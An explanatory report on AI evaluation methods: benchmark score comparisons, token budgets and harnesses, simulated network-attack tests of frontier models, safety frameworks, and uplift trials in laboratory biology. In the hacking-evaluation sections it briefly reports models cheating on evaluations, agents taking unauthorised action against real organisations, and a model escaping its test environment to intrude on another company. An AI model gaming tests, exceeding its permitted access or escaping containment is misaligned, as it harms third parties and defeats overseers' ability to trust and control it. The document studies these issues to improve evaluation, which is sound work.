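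Anthropic's models scored 98.98% in Schema, but this does not show that they are better than GPT-5.6 Sol. Claude Opus 4.8 played first, and the stronger Claude Fable 5 replayed any game with a score below 80. GPT-5.6 Sol replayed its own games below 80 with more reasoning effort. In both cases the higher score counted, which raises the average even if the second player is no better than the first. If each run of a game is equally likely to score 100 or 60, one run averages 80, while replaying every 60 once and keeping the better result averages 90. This could explain a gain of a few points, but hardly a rise from 38% to 95%.

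Scores also depend on which games are used. Strands Agents' *Our production SDK hit 99.95% on ARC-AGI-3* contrasts its harness's score with Claude Opus 5's official 30.16%. Official scores come from the semi-private games, and GPT-5.6 Sol scored almost twice as high on the public games when the same harness was used for both sets. Developers can also study the public games while building a harness.

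Tools raise a similar problem for comparisons with people. The foundation tested GPT-6 Astra in another harness, PRO-LONG, which let it run code. The model wrote a few programs for each game, such as a maze solver. The human testers had no such tools, so ARC Prize describes these results as the combined performance of the model and its tools.

### The coding scores of September 2026

Four companies released models in the first days of September 2026, and each published results on DeepSWE, a test of programming agents. *The Era of Agentic Benchmaxxing* (Marie, 2026) lists the scores as 75.4% for Meta's Muse Spark 1.3, 74.1% for GPT-6 Astra, 73.7% for Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash and 67.4% for Claude Fable 5.1. Ranked by these scores alone, Meta comes first and Anthropic last.

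Each company had run its own model in its own way and taken most rival scores from elsewhere. Google and Meta said they took their rivals' scores from a public leaderboard. OpenAI's table exactly repeated a row of four rival scores from Anthropic's announcement. Marie sees nothing wrong with reusing a score if the conditions are the same and the source is clear. He objects that a new model may get the newest harness and the highest reasoning setting while its rivals appear with older results at lower settings.

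Several companies' test results show how much the conditions affected scores. On AutomationBench, Anthropic reported 26.9% for Claude Opus 5 and 19.6% for GPT-5.6 Sol, while Meta reported 50.3% and 46.7%, respectively. Both companies scored Opus 5 higher, but comparing Anthropic's score for Opus 5 with Meta's for GPT-5.6 Sol would put GPT-5.6 Sol ahead.

The gap between first and last on DeepSWE was 8 points, and a change of harness can produce a larger one. SWE-agent, an earlier programming harness, raised the score of a single model, GPT-4 Turbo, by 10.7 points. The order of the four on DeepSWE could therefore come entirely from their setups. GPT-4 Turbo is a much older model and took a different test, so we can't use its gain to estimate how far the DeepSWE scores would move.

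Artificial Analysis, an outside tester, ranked the models differently. On its Coding Agent Index, which TNW quotes, Fable 5.1 led with 70 and GPT-6 Astra scored 67 in Codex, OpenAI's coding harness. The index covers other tasks, so it doesn't disprove the DeepSWE figures, but it makes Fable's last place there look doubtful.

TNW reports that Fortune compared saved copies of OpenAI's announcement and found that five metrics had changed. Fable 5.1's score on FrontierMath went from 87.8% to 78% and then to 83%. OpenAI told Fortune that most evaluation scores vary by a few points depending on the model version, the harness and the run. A lead of one or two points is therefore very weak evidence that one model is better than another.

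### Services that combine several models

Some AI products send each request to one of several models. When OpenAI introduced GPT-5 in ChatGPT in August 2025, a router passed easy messages to a fast model and harder ones to a slower reasoning model. Artificial Analysis' *Claude Fable 5.2 (max)* labels Anthropic's model "Max, Default Fallback", which suggests that a second model may answer some requests.

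Critics of comparing such a service with a single model say the service has an extra advantage because it can combine the strengths of several models. The usual reply is that customers buy the service and have no reason to care how many models it uses.

In an invented example, 60 of 100 requests are easy and 40 are hard. A small model costs $0.10 per request and solves 95% of the easy requests and 30% of the hard ones. A large model costs $1 per request and solves 95% of the easy requests and 80% of the hard ones.

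| Setup | Requests solved | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Small model alone | 69 | $10 |
| Large model alone | 89 | $100 |
| Router that never makes a mistake | 89 | $46 |
| Router that sends ten hard requests to the small model | 84 | $37 |

The perfect router does no better than the large model but costs less than half as much. A table of scores alone would not show its only advantage. The saving depends on the mix of requests. On a benchmark with only hard questions, the perfect router would use the large model every time and save nothing, so the benchmark's cost figure would be of little use to a company whose requests are mostly easy.

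The reply is right when the claim is about a product, as long as the comparison includes the cost and the date. The date matters because the operator can change the router without renaming the service. The reply doesn't work for a claim that one company has the better model. To test that, the tester should run each model in the service separately or give the rival a router too. OpenAI did something close to the first after the 2025 programming finals, when it reported how many problems each of its models had solved.

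A leaderboard can also list combined systems separately from single models. In its review of that year's results, ARC Prize (2025) reported that the best single commercial model on ARC-AGI-2, Claude Opus 4.5, scored 37.6% at $2.20 a task. In a different category, it listed a system that the company Poetiq had built on Gemini 3 Pro, which scored 54% at $30 a task. Readers could see that Poetiq's system scored higher but cost almost fourteen times as much.

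A router has to choose a model without knowing whether the answer will be right. Schema's rule for replaying games used the scores, but OpenAI notes that models playing ARC-AGI-3 cannot see them. A service in ordinary use would need some other sign that the first model had failed.

### American and Chinese models in a government test

In April 2026, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, tested DeepSeek V4 Pro, a Chinese model that anyone can download. CAISI (2026) concluded that the model was about eight months behind the American frontier. DeepSeek's own results had put it level with Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, which were then about two months old.

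For tasks that required an agent, CAISI ran every model in the same simple agent from Inspect, an open-source testing toolkit, with a limit of 500,000 or 1 million weighted tokens. It ran DeepSeek's model on rented processors with the developer's recommended settings. To check for mistakes in its setup, CAISI reproduced DeepSeek's published score on GPQA-Diamond, a set of difficult science questions.

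| Test | DeepSeek V4 Pro | Claude Opus 4.6 | GPT-5.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three mathematics contests | 96–97% | 92–95% | 96–100% |
| GPQA-Diamond (science) | 90% | 91% | 96% |
| SWE-Bench Verified (programming) | 74% | 79% | 81% |
| PortBench (programming, unpublished) | 44% | 60% | 78% |
| CTF-Archive-Diamond (hacking) | 32% | 46% | 71% |
| ARC-AGI-2 (puzzles, semi-private) | 46% | 63% | 79% |

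CAISI combined the results with item response theory, giving equal weight to five fields. On its scale, each additional 200 points triples the odds of solving a task. DeepSeek's model scored 800, Opus 4.6 scored 999 and GPT-5.5 scored 1,260, so GPT-5.5's odds of solving a given task were about 12.5 times those of DeepSeek's model (3^(460/200)).

DeepSeek's model beat Opus 4.6 on all three mathematics contests but fell well behind on the last three tests in the table, so the size of the lag depends heavily on which tests are included. CAISI says it committed to its set of tests in advance, which matters because an evaluator who picked tests after seeing the results could produce almost any lag. Two of the tests DeepSeek's model did badly on, PortBench and ARC-AGI-2, use private questions, so no developer could easily have tuned a model to them. This supports CAISI's estimate over DeepSeek's.

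The choice of harness is open to more doubt. CAISI acknowledges that its scores on SWE-Bench Verified tend to be lower than other evaluators', probably because of differences in prompts, harness and token budget. Every model faced the same conditions, but results on ARC-AGI-3 show that a simple harness can lower one model's score far more than another's. The harness can't explain the whole gap between DeepSeek's model and Opus 4.6, because DeepSeek's model also trailed by 17 points on ARC-AGI-2, which needs no agent. Running both models in a second harness on PortBench and the hacking test would show how much of the rest of the gap comes from the harness. DeepSeek's hacking score is also partly an estimate from a subset of the tasks.

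To compare costs, CAISI looked for an American model that was neither much worse than DeepSeek's on public tests nor much more expensive per token. Only GPT-5.4 mini qualified. DeepSeek's model was cheaper on five of seven tests, ranging from 53% cheaper to 41% more expensive than GPT-5.4 mini.

The calculation used each developer's listed prices, and which model is cheaper at those prices depends on the mix of tokens a task uses. DeepSeek charged $1.74 per million tokens of new input, $0.0145 per million of repeated input and $3.48 per million of output. The corresponding prices for GPT-5.4 mini were $0.75, $0.075 and $4.50. Suppose an agent reads 100,000 new tokens and writes 20,000. If it also rereads 1 million tokens of its own history, the task costs about $0.26 with DeepSeek and $0.24 with GPT-5.4 mini. If it rereads 3 million, the costs are about $0.29 and $0.39. DeepSeek is therefore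 cheaper for long tasks at these prices, as long as both models use similar numbers of tokens.

CAISI compared costs only on tasks that both models solved. This keeps a model from looking cheap just because it stops early, but it leaves out the money a customer would spend on failed attempts and the cost of solving tasks that only one model solved.

Readers also have a political reason to be cautious about CAISI's evaluations. When NIST announced CAISI's earlier evaluation of DeepSeek's models, the Commerce Secretary, Howard Lutnick, said it made clear that "American AI dominates". CAISI had found the Chinese models behind on both performance and cost. In its 2026 evaluation, CAISI found DeepSeek's model cheaper on most tests, which did not suit that message, and it published its token limits, settings and prices for others to check.

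## Setting conditions for tests of dangerous capabilities

CAISI ran DeepSeek's model and its American rivals in the same simple agent to measure the gap between them. Equal conditions suit that purpose, but they can be wrong for testing whether a model could help someone break into a company's network or make a weapon. An attacker has no reason to keep to the token limit set for a comparison. The designer of such a test should start from a threat actor, a particular kind of person or group that might misuse the model, and give the model the money, tools and time that this actor could give it.

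The result of a test can depend heavily on who the actor is. Suppose each attack by an AI agent costs $50 in tokens and has an independent 2% chance of working. Someone with $500 can make ten attempts and has an 18% chance that at least one works. A criminal group with $10,000 can make 200 attempts and has a 98% chance. But if the first failure alerts a security team that closes every way in, both have a 2% chance. A test designer who wants to match these actors has to decide both how much money each one has and what happens after a failed attempt.

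Actors also differ in how they get the model. A customer of an online service has to get past the model's refusals and the company's monitoring, and the company can close the account. Someone who downloads an open-weight model, which anyone can run on their own machines, can retrain it to stop refusing, and no company monitors how they use it. If the actor is a person who follows the model's advice rather than having it do the work, only an uplift study can measure the effect.

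### What success and failure show

Nobody can match an attacker's conditions exactly, so a test will usually be harder or easier than the real attack. The meaning of a result depends on whether the test was harder or easier.

| Test conditions | If the model succeeds | If the model fails |
|---|---|---|
| Harder than the actor's | Strong evidence that the actor could succeed | Little evidence either way |
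| Easier than the actor's | Little evidence about a real attack | Strong evidence that the actor would fail |

A failure on a small budget is a poor reason to call a model safe. The model may have run out of tokens, refused to help, deliberately done badly or been unlucky. A model that succeeds 22% of the time would still fail 12 attempts in a row about 5% of the time, and an attacker who made ten attempts with it would have a 92% chance of at least one success.

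A model's success in an easy setting can also be misread as evidence that it would succeed in a harder one. In April 2026, the UK's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, reported results from The Last Ones, a simulated 32-step attack on a company network. Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview completed the whole attack in 3 of its 10 attempts, the first model to do so. The simulation had no defenders, few defensive tools and no penalty for setting off alarms, so it could not show whether the model would succeed against a well-defended network. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *AI Security Institute Advocates Security Best Practices After Mythos Test*, the Institute concluded that the model could attack small, weakly defended networks once someone had gained access, but that it "cannot say for sure" about well-defended ones.

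Evaluators also have to check that a success is real. In July 2026, the AI Security Institute reported that models had cheated in all of its hacking evaluations. Exploiting a flaw in the test software does not show that a model can carry out the attack the test was meant to represent.

### The UK study of inference compute

A small budget hides more of a model's ability on some tasks than on others. McFadyen and colleagues, who work mainly at the AI Security Institute, measured this with 12 models released between April 2025 and April 2026. They tested six models on five main benchmarks in mathematics, medicine, programming and expert knowledge, and reused the Institute's earlier results from two hacking tests, one with ten models and the other with five. Only two models were tested on all seven.

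In the main experiment, every model used the same simple harness and made five attempts at each task under each of two feedback conditions. Each model summarised long histories and could submit up to 999 answers in one attempt, though a second model stopped it if it kept submitting the same answer.

| Benchmark | Usual token budget | Largest budget in the study | Average gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Humanity's Last Exam (expert knowledge) | 64,000 | 5 million | 11.9 points |
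| FrontierMath (mathematics) | 1 million | 10 million | 11.7 points |
| TerminalBench (command-line tasks) | 0.9 to 7.3 million | 10 million | 1.3 points |
| SWE-Bench Pro (programming) | 0.5 to 16 million | 30 million | 0.3 points |
| HealthBench (medicine) | 16,000 | 10 million | 0.3 points |
| 71 short hacking exercises | Not given | 50 million | Not given; all ten models still improving |
| The Last Ones (network attack) | Not given | 100 million | Not given; three of five models still improving |

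McFadyen and colleagues describe their token budgets as 10 to 1,000 times the usual ones, which is true of FrontierMath, Humanity's Last Exam and HealthBench. On TerminalBench and SWE-Bench Pro, however, the new limit was less than twice the top of the usual range, and the gains in the table are measured from that top. The small gains on these two benchmarks reflect the large budgets evaluators already use for programming, so they aren't evidence that programming needs few tokens. On HealthBench, by contrast, using more than 600 times as many tokens added almost nothing.

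The two large gains are averages across models, with a wide spread of 10 to 11 points either way. FrontierMath's 11.7-point gain is also less certain than it looks, because the study used only twelve of its problems and the gain amounts to less than one and a half of them.

The last two rows matter most for judging danger. All ten models were still improving at the hacking exercises when they reached 50 million tokens, so even that budget did not show the most they could do. On The Last Ones, the oldest and newest of the five models levelled off, probably for opposite reasons. Claude Sonnet 4.5 seems to have reached the limit of its ability, while Mythos Preview had already completed most of the steps.

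### Why "correct" is a hint

In one of the two feedback conditions, the software only confirmed that it had saved the model's submitted answer. In the other, it returned whether the answer was right (or a partial score on HealthBench), and the attempt ended at the first fully correct answer.

On Humanity's Last Exam, repeated submissions raised the score by 25.2 points with feedback and by 9.3 without it. On SWE-Bench Pro, the gains were 16.0 points with feedback and 12.7 without it. The other three benchmarks showed no statistically significant effect.

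Feedback is a form of help because recognising a right answer is part of the task. A model that can't choose between ten possible answers doesn't need to if it can submit them all and find out which is right. Being told that an answer is wrong also helps, because a model that would have stopped there keeps looking.

The models had some help even in the condition without feedback, because a task counted as solved if any submission was right. When McFadyen and colleagues counted only the first or the last submission, scores fell on most benchmarks. They fell furthest on HealthBench, where models often reached a good answer and then replaced it with a worse one. Scores did not fall on SWE-Bench Pro, because models that found a correct program kept it.

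Whether feedback belongs in a safety test depends on what the actor would find out anyway. Feedback is realistic in a hacking test, but if the actor couldn't check the model's advice, the designer should count only the model's final answer.

The same reasoning applies to dividing a token budget. When McFadyen and colleagues split the same number of tokens among ten separate attempts, the average score rose from 42% to 61% on Humanity's Last Exam but only from 63% to 65% on FrontierMath. Both increases again depend on someone picking out the right answer. Some of the newest models scored lower on FrontierMath with ten short attempts than with one long one.

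### Comparing one generation of models with the next

Testing with a small token budget can also understate how fast models are improving. On FrontierMath, the two oldest models levelled off early, while later ones generally kept improving as they used more tokens. Suppose an old model scores 30% with 1 million tokens and 35% with 50 million, and a new one scores 40% and 80%. An evaluator who tests only with 1 million tokens would report an improvement of 10 points, but an attacker who uses 50 million would have gained 45.

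McFadyen and colleagues therefore recommend testing each generation over the same wide range of budgets and reporting the whole score curve. Comparing the new model's score at 50 million tokens with the old model's published score at 1 million would be the opposite mistake. It would show a gain of 50 points and attribute the effect of the larger budget to the new model.

A cap on tokens can still be useful for following a trend. According to Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections*, the Institute used a limit of 2.5 million tokens to estimate time horizons for hacking. In February 2026, it estimated that the horizon at 80% reliability was doubling every 4.7 months, down from an estimate of 8 months in November 2025. METR quotes the Institute as explaining that without the cap, models succeeded too often for it to calculate a horizon. However, a horizon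 measured under the cap is not an estimate of what an attacker could do.

Such a cap is low in money terms. An attempt at a simulated network attack that used 100 million tokens cost about $85 with Claude Opus 4.5 or 4.6, $46 with the open-weight model GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4 Pro, according to Institute figures reported by The Decoder. At the Opus price, 2.5 million tokens cost about $2, and few attackers would give up after spending so little. Equal token limits are also not equal budgets, since the money for one attempt with Opus would pay for 71 with DeepSeek V4 Pro.

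All these results come from one simple harness, which McFadyen and colleagues chose so that others could repeat the work. They regard their scores as a lower bound on what the models could score with a better harness. None of the 12 models is current.

### Reading the conditions of Zero Energy

The AI Security Institute's next series of simulated networks included a much harder one, Zero Energy. The Institute's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) explains that this network had stronger security than The Last Ones and no weakness planted for the model to find. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra took over the network without human help in all 12 of its runs, and GPT-6 Astra did so in all 11 of its runs that finished. The older GPT-5.6 Sol never succeeded.

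Twelve successes in twelve attempts are good evidence of reliability under these conditions. A model with a true success rate of 78% would succeed in all twelve only about 5% of the time. How far the result applies to real attacks depends on four conditions.

The Institute tested the models without the safeguards OpenAI applies in public use, so the result describes what the models can do, not what an ordinary customer can get from them. According to Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026), OpenAI launched GPT-6.2 Astra with tighter safeguards and reserved a more permissive version for approved security specialists. To estimate the danger from customers, someone has to test separately how well those safeguards work.

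Testing a model with its safeguards switched off is realistic for an attacker who steals the model or finds a reliable way around them. It may also show what open-weight models will be able to do later. In July, the AI Security Institute found that recent open-weight models matched the hacking ability of closed models released four to seven months earlier. But the Institute warned that this gap does not predict whether open-weight models will match the most recent jumps in ability.

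Zero Energy had automated security controls but no security team to detect and respond to an intruder. The test therefore can't show whether the model could avoid detection or keep its access. The lack of a team matters more because the attack was slow. *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (Constantin, 2026) reports median times of 15.4 hours for GPT-6.2 Astra and 42.6 hours for GPT-6 Astra, so a team would have had most of a day or longer to react.

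Because of a setup mistake, the models could reach more of the internal systems than the Institute had intended, although they had no passwords. In effect, they started like an attacker who already had a foothold in the network. The result is therefore evidence that the models can take over such a network from inside, but much weaker evidence that they can break in from the internet. The extra access did not make the task easy, since GPT-5.6 Sol apparently had it too and still failed. The Institute plans to test the two starting points separately in the next version.

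The median cost of a successful run was $168 for GPT-6.2 Astra and $429 for GPT-6 Astra. Almost any attacker could afford either, so the price of computing would not limit such attacks to governments or large criminal groups. These figures leave out what an attacker would have to do to get the model without its safeguards. The five hours in Constantin's title and the accompanying $50 cost come from the single fastest run.

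Other conditions made the test harder than a real attack. The models had no internet access, which an attacker would have. The network was smaller than most companies' and had no cloud services or real users, which left fewer ways in but also less to search. Partly for these reasons, the Institute calls the result "a floor, not a ceiling". It also acknowledges that GPT-5.6 Sol might have succeeded with more time, more tokens or different prompts. The jump from no successes to twelve out of twelve was therefore measured under one set of limits, and GPT-5.6 Sol's failures don't prove that it lacks the ability.

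Matching an attacker's internet access is also difficult because the test itself can become dangerous. Martin (2026), in *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders*, reports that models from Google, Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta reached real systems during security tests in the summer of 2026. The Institute disclosed that agents in one of its routine hacking tests had taken sustained, unauthorised action against real people and organisations. A designer may therefore have to accept less realistic conditions and state which way those conditions bias the result.

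*Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, by a second evaluator, Irregular, describes tests on real software and hardware. The model succeeded on 63% of easy challenges and 39% of hard ones, up from 14% and 17% for GPT-5.6 Sol, but solved none in the highest category, Elite. Its perfect record on Zero Energy therefore does not mean that it can defeat every target. However, it might have solved some Elite challenges with a larger budget or a better harness.

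Some press coverage said the model had done in five hours what took people five months. Thesis9 points out that the five months were spent building the network, so the figures don't compare human attackers with AI ones.

### What laws and company frameworks require

The European Union's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025) sets out how developers of advanced models can meet their obligations under the AI Act. Companies may follow the code or show in another way that they comply (artificialintelligenceact.eu, *Overview of the Code of Practice*, 2025). The European Commission's powers to enforce the underlying rules were due to begin on 2 August 2026.

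Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Elicitation for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2025) summarises the code's rule on elicitation. Developers that sign the code must use methods that are at least state of the art, keep evaluators from underestimating a model, and keep the model from deceiving them. The methods must also match the abilities of potential misusers and the way the developer expects people to use the model. Examples include changing the inference compute, harness, tools and prompts, and training the model further.

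These requirements can conflict, because a lone novice does not have state-of-the-art methods. Since the code says "at least", the sensible reading is that a developer should first measure what the model can do with the best methods, then test how much of that a weaker actor could achieve. The rule as summarised does not specify any actor's budget, so two companies could both claim to follow it while using very different token limits.

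The companies' own frameworks use similar ideas:

- OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, in its April 2025 version, tells evaluators to approximate what the adversary in a given threat scenario could get out of the model. They should use the highest settings, the best available harness and a version of the model that rarely refuses.
- Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, in its 2024 and 2025 versions, called for tests without safety training and for the resources of a realistic attacker, such as a harness, further training and expert prompts. Version 3.4 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), in force since July, includes regular Risk Reports and rules on the access that outside reviewers receive.
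- Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework, in its 2025 versions, asks for suitable harnesses and other additions so that the tests cover the systems people are likely to build with the model.

OpenAI bases its test conditions on an adversary and Google DeepMind bases them on future products, so their tests could differ. A harness that makes a model a good office assistant may do little to improve its hacking, and a criminal group might build tools that no company would sell.

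Frameworks also need a rule for unclear evidence. OpenAI's highest level for hacking, called Critical, covers models that can devise and carry out new attacks on well-defended targets when given only a general goal. Before it released Astra, OpenAI wrote that early results were so strong it could not rule out this level, and it strengthened its safeguards without waiting for proof. That was reasonable because negative results are weak evidence, and waiting for a clear success would leave a dangerous model with weaker protection until someone found the right harness. OpenAI later rated GPT-6.2 Astra Critical, and the Institute said Zero Energy supported the rating.

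Actual practice varies more than the written rules. According to the Future of Life Institute, Anthropic reported flexible token limits in its hacking tests of Claude Sonnet 4.5 in 2025, and scores over five attempts for some tests about biological and similar weapons. Outside evaluators often can't do as much. Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026) say in *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* that outside evaluators frequently get limited access to the model, little information and little time. The EU code provides for them to have "appropriate" access but doesn't define the term. If an outside evaluator has a week with a model that still refuses dangerous requests and finds no danger, that result offers little reassurance, although finding one would confirm it exists.

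### Does maximal elicitation exaggerate the risk?

A test with the safeguards off, no defenders and experts running the harness can represent a situation that few attackers are in. Someone who reads that a model took over a hardened network for $168 in such a test may conclude that any teenager can now do the same, and governments might then restrict useful models. Martin reported in September 2026 that nobody had yet seen a rise in attacks comparable to the record number of security patches software makers had issued since June.

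That observation is weak evidence of safety. It predates the release of GPT-6.2 Astra, criminals may need time to adopt new tools, and the patches may have prevented some attacks. There has also been at least one real intrusion. *The Offensive Frontier* (2026), a report by the American consultancy Booz Allen, describes a model that escaped its test environment in July and broke into the systems of another company, Hugging Face.

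The main argument for maximal elicitation is that a model's abilities can grow after its release. People keep building better harnesses for it, and attackers can use them too. On the public games of ARC-AGI-3, better harnesses raised GPT-5.6 Sol's score about sevenfold within a few months, without any change to the model. Attackers should expect smaller gains against a target they can't study in advance. Even so, a test that added a margin of a few points to the first score would have badly underestimated what the model could do.

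Booz Allen similarly argues that testing a model alone understates the hacking risk it poses when combined with a harness and tools. The Next Web's *A cheap piece of software erased Booz Allen’s own AI threat ranking* reports that the differences between models in Booz Allen's ranking disappeared once the consultancy added such software. The article also warns that one figure in Booz Allen's report is unverified and supports something the consultancy sells.

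The argument about later tools justifies a large budget, a strong harness and further training, because attackers may have all of these within months. It does not justify help that no attacker will ever get, such as a program that identifies correct answers when the real task offers no such check. It also does not justify leaving out the defenders when the claim is about well-defended companies, since those companies will still have security teams when harnesses improve. An evaluator can avoid most of the exaggeration by running the model at several budgets and stating which actors could afford each, instead of publishing only the highest score.

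How much a developer should allow for future tools depends on whether it can tighten safeguards or withdraw the model after release. METR (2025) includes safety margins in its example of a framework that follows the EU code, so that a developer acts before a model reaches the dangerous level. A company that runs its model as an online service can manage with a smaller margin, because it can test the model again when a better harness appears and respond to the results. The developer of an open-weight model can't take the weights back, so it has to allow for every later improvement before publishing them.

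## Designing the control group in a study of AI uplift

An uplift study measures how much an AI system improves people's performance. Researchers randomly assign participants to a group with the AI system or a control group without it, give both groups the same task and compare the results. Because assignment is random, the groups should be similar in skill and motivation, so a large difference in their results probably comes from the AI. The size of that difference depends on both the model and what the control group is allowed to use.

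### Difference, ratio and odds ratio

Suppose 10% of the control group and 30% of the AI group complete a task. The uplift is 20 percentage points as a difference and 3 as a ratio. *Evaluating Human-AI Safety* (Vaccaro, Song and colleagues, 2026) recommends the ratio because it allows comparisons between tasks with different scoring scales. But a rise from 1% to 3% also has a ratio of 3, with two more successes per hundred people instead of twenty. Readers need both groups' success rates to tell these cases apart.

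If nobody in the control group succeeds, the ratio is infinite. Vaccaro and colleagues treat this as a warning that the AI has given people a new ability, but in a small study it can easily happen by chance. If 5% of people would succeed without AI, there is about a 60% chance that everyone in a control group of ten will fail.

Some studies report an odds ratio instead. The odds are the number of successes for each failure. In the example, they are 1 to 9 without AI and 3 to 7 with it, so the odds ratio is about 3.9. Zhang and colleagues wrote that novices with AI were 4.16 times more accurate than the control group in their computer-based study, but that figure is an odds ratio. Accuracy rose from about 5% to just over 17%, a factor of about three and a half.

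The word "uplift" also suggests an improvement, although AI can make people worse at a task. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) notes that "treatment effect" covers gains, losses and no change. It adds that companies use "uplift" inconsistently, and that OpenAI has applied it to differences between versions of a model rather than between people.

### Total uplift and the extra uplift of a new model

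Comparing people who have the model with a control group that has only the internet shows the model's total uplift. If the control group also has an older model, the comparison shows the new model's extra uplift. Suppose 10% of people complete a task with the internet alone, 20% with the internet and last year's model, and 25% with the internet and the new model. The new model's total uplift is 15 percentage points, and its extra uplift over last year's model is 5.

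Total uplift matters when deciding how much protection such models need. If a malicious user could still get the old model, the new model's extra uplift matters when deciding whether releasing it would make things worse. Nobody can withdraw older open-weight models, so the help they provide belongs in the baseline.

A developer that measures only extra uplift can miss a large change that arrives in small steps. In the example, the success rate with the new model is 1.25 times the rate with the old one. Five such steps would multiply the rate by 1.25⁵, or about 3. A study with three groups can measure both kinds of uplift, but it needs 50% more people than a study with two groups of the same size.

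### Who takes part, and on what terms

Active Site, a research nonprofit, ran the largest public trial of AI help with laboratory biology in the summer of 2025. In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) describe how they made the main design choices.

To recruit novices, one study accepted only people with no more than two weeks of hands-on experience in the relevant techniques. A study of novices may also need a minimum level of knowledge, because someone who can't understand the task will fail with or without AI. Gupta, Mohanty and colleagues (2026), in *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models*, set both limits in a study for Amazon. Participants in its biology tasks needed at least one relevant college course but could not have completed a degree in the field.

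Everyone in Active Site's trial had four hours of training in using AI before learning which group they were in. This kept the training the same across groups. A determined attacker might practise for much longer, so the result applies to people with modest skill at using AI.

The AI group could use models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI without safety classifiers, the filters that block dangerous requests. The result, like those from Zero Energy, therefore doesn't show how much help ordinary customers could get. Zhang and colleagues gave participants models that sometimes refused, but 89.6% of those with AI gave no sign of trouble getting past the safeguards.

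Participants in Active Site's trial worked alone. Studies of teams need more participants because team members share what they learn, so researchers have to assign each team as a whole to one condition. Fifty people in teams of five therefore provide only ten results to compare. In an early study by the research organisation RAND, which Gupta and colleagues summarise, 15 teams planned biological attacks with or without a language model. The quality of the plans did not differ significantly between the two conditions, but a study of 15 teams could have detected only a very large effect, and the models dated from 2023.

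### What happened in Active Site's trial

The researchers randomly assigned 77 of the 153 participants to use AI and the internet, and the other 76 to use only the internet. Both groups had 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks to attempt five tasks that resemble steps in building a virus from its genetic sequence. They received safety training but no protocols, so they had to work out which methods and materials to use. The researchers replaced anything dangerous with a harmless substitute.

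The main outcome was whether a participant completed all three core tasks, which were growing human cells, assembling DNA and producing a virus.

| Task | AI and internet | Internet only |
|---|---|---|
| All three core tasks | 5.2% | 6.6% |
| Growing cells | 69% | 55% |
| Assembling DNA | 16% | 18% |
| Producing a virus | 18% | 12% |
| Warm-up: measuring small volumes of liquid | 82% | 78% |
| Extension: measuring RNA | 10% | 7% |

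Four people with AI and five without it completed the core tasks. Hong and colleagues tested only for improvement, so their test could not have shown that AI did harm. It gave P = 0.759, which means that if AI had no effect, a result at least this favourable to AI would occur about 76% of the time.

The secondary results tend to favor the AI group. The difference in growing cells was just short of the usual threshold for significance (P = 0.059). It was significant among people who attended at least 35 sessions, where 80% succeeded with AI and 63% without, but dropping people after random assignment can make the groups less alike. People with AI also grew cells successfully about six days sooner, so a shorter trial might have shown a larger gap.

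The AI group was ahead at 21 of the 22 steps that the researchers tracked, but the steps aren't independent. Someone who reaches the fifth step has already passed the first four, so a few good participants can put their group ahead at every stage. When Hong and colleagues combined all five tasks in one statistical model, they estimated that AI raised success on a typical task by a factor of 1.42, with a 95% interval from 0.74 to 2.62. They chose this analysis after seeing how few people finished, which is a reason to trust it less than the main outcome.

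The participants' accounts suggest why AI helped so little. Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single AI model, perhaps because a video shows how to hold and move things. Models often gave wrong answers about which DNA pieces and materials to choose, and beginners may not have known enough to notice. People who used AI more were no more likely to succeed at growing cells.

### How large an effect could the trial have missed?

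A study's statistical power is its chance of detecting an effect that really exists. For two groups of equal size, the number of people each group needs is approximately

n = (z₁ + z₂)² × [p_C(1 − p_C) + p_A(1 − p_A)] / (p_A − p_C)²,

where p_C and p_A are the true success rates without and with AI. The values z₁ = 1.96 and z₂ = 0.84 correspond to the usual 5% significance level, with a test that looks for change in either direction, and 80% power.

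With p_C = 6.6% and p_A = 22%, the formula gives n = 77, about the size of Active Site's groups. For the trial to have an 80% chance of detecting an effect, AI would have had to more than triple the success rate, to about 22%, or to about 20% with a test only for improvement. Detecting a doubling, from 6.6% to 13.2%, would take roughly 320 people in each group. Hong and colleagues calculated that their trial had only a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds, a rise to about 12%.

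The researchers had planned for a much easier task. Their pilot simulations gave estimated success rates of 18.8% without AI and 40.4% with it, and the experts and forecasters they surveyed predicted 12% and 27%. Both sets of estimates were too high, even for the control group. The trial was still large for the field. Paskov, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *RCTs for Frontier AI Governance*, interviewed 16 people who run such studies, and the median study they discussed had 110 participants.

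The 95% interval for the ratio on the main outcome runs from 0.24 to 2.62, which includes a doubling but excludes the fivefold increase that Vaccaro and colleagues use as an example of a worrying effect. The trial is therefore good evidence that the models of mid-2025 did not make novices five times as likely to succeed, but it does not show that they didn't help.

Researchers disagree about how strict such tests should be. Vaccaro and colleagues want at least 95% power, because missing a dangerous effect is worse than raising a false alarm. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* recommends a significance threshold of 0.005 for new claims about AI's effects, to avoid false positives. At that threshold and the usual 80% power, Active Site's trial could have detected only a rise to about 28% or more. The stricter threshold makes sense for a scientific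 claim that AI helps people, but it would be a poor rule for deciding that a model is safe, because it makes missing a real effect more likely.

Measuring a different outcome can help more than recruiting more people. If half of the control group succeeded at a task, groups of 77 people would be enough to detect a rise to about 72%, which is only 1.4 times the control group's rate. Intermediate steps are useful outcomes to measure for this reason, although helping someone through one step is less alarming than helping them finish.

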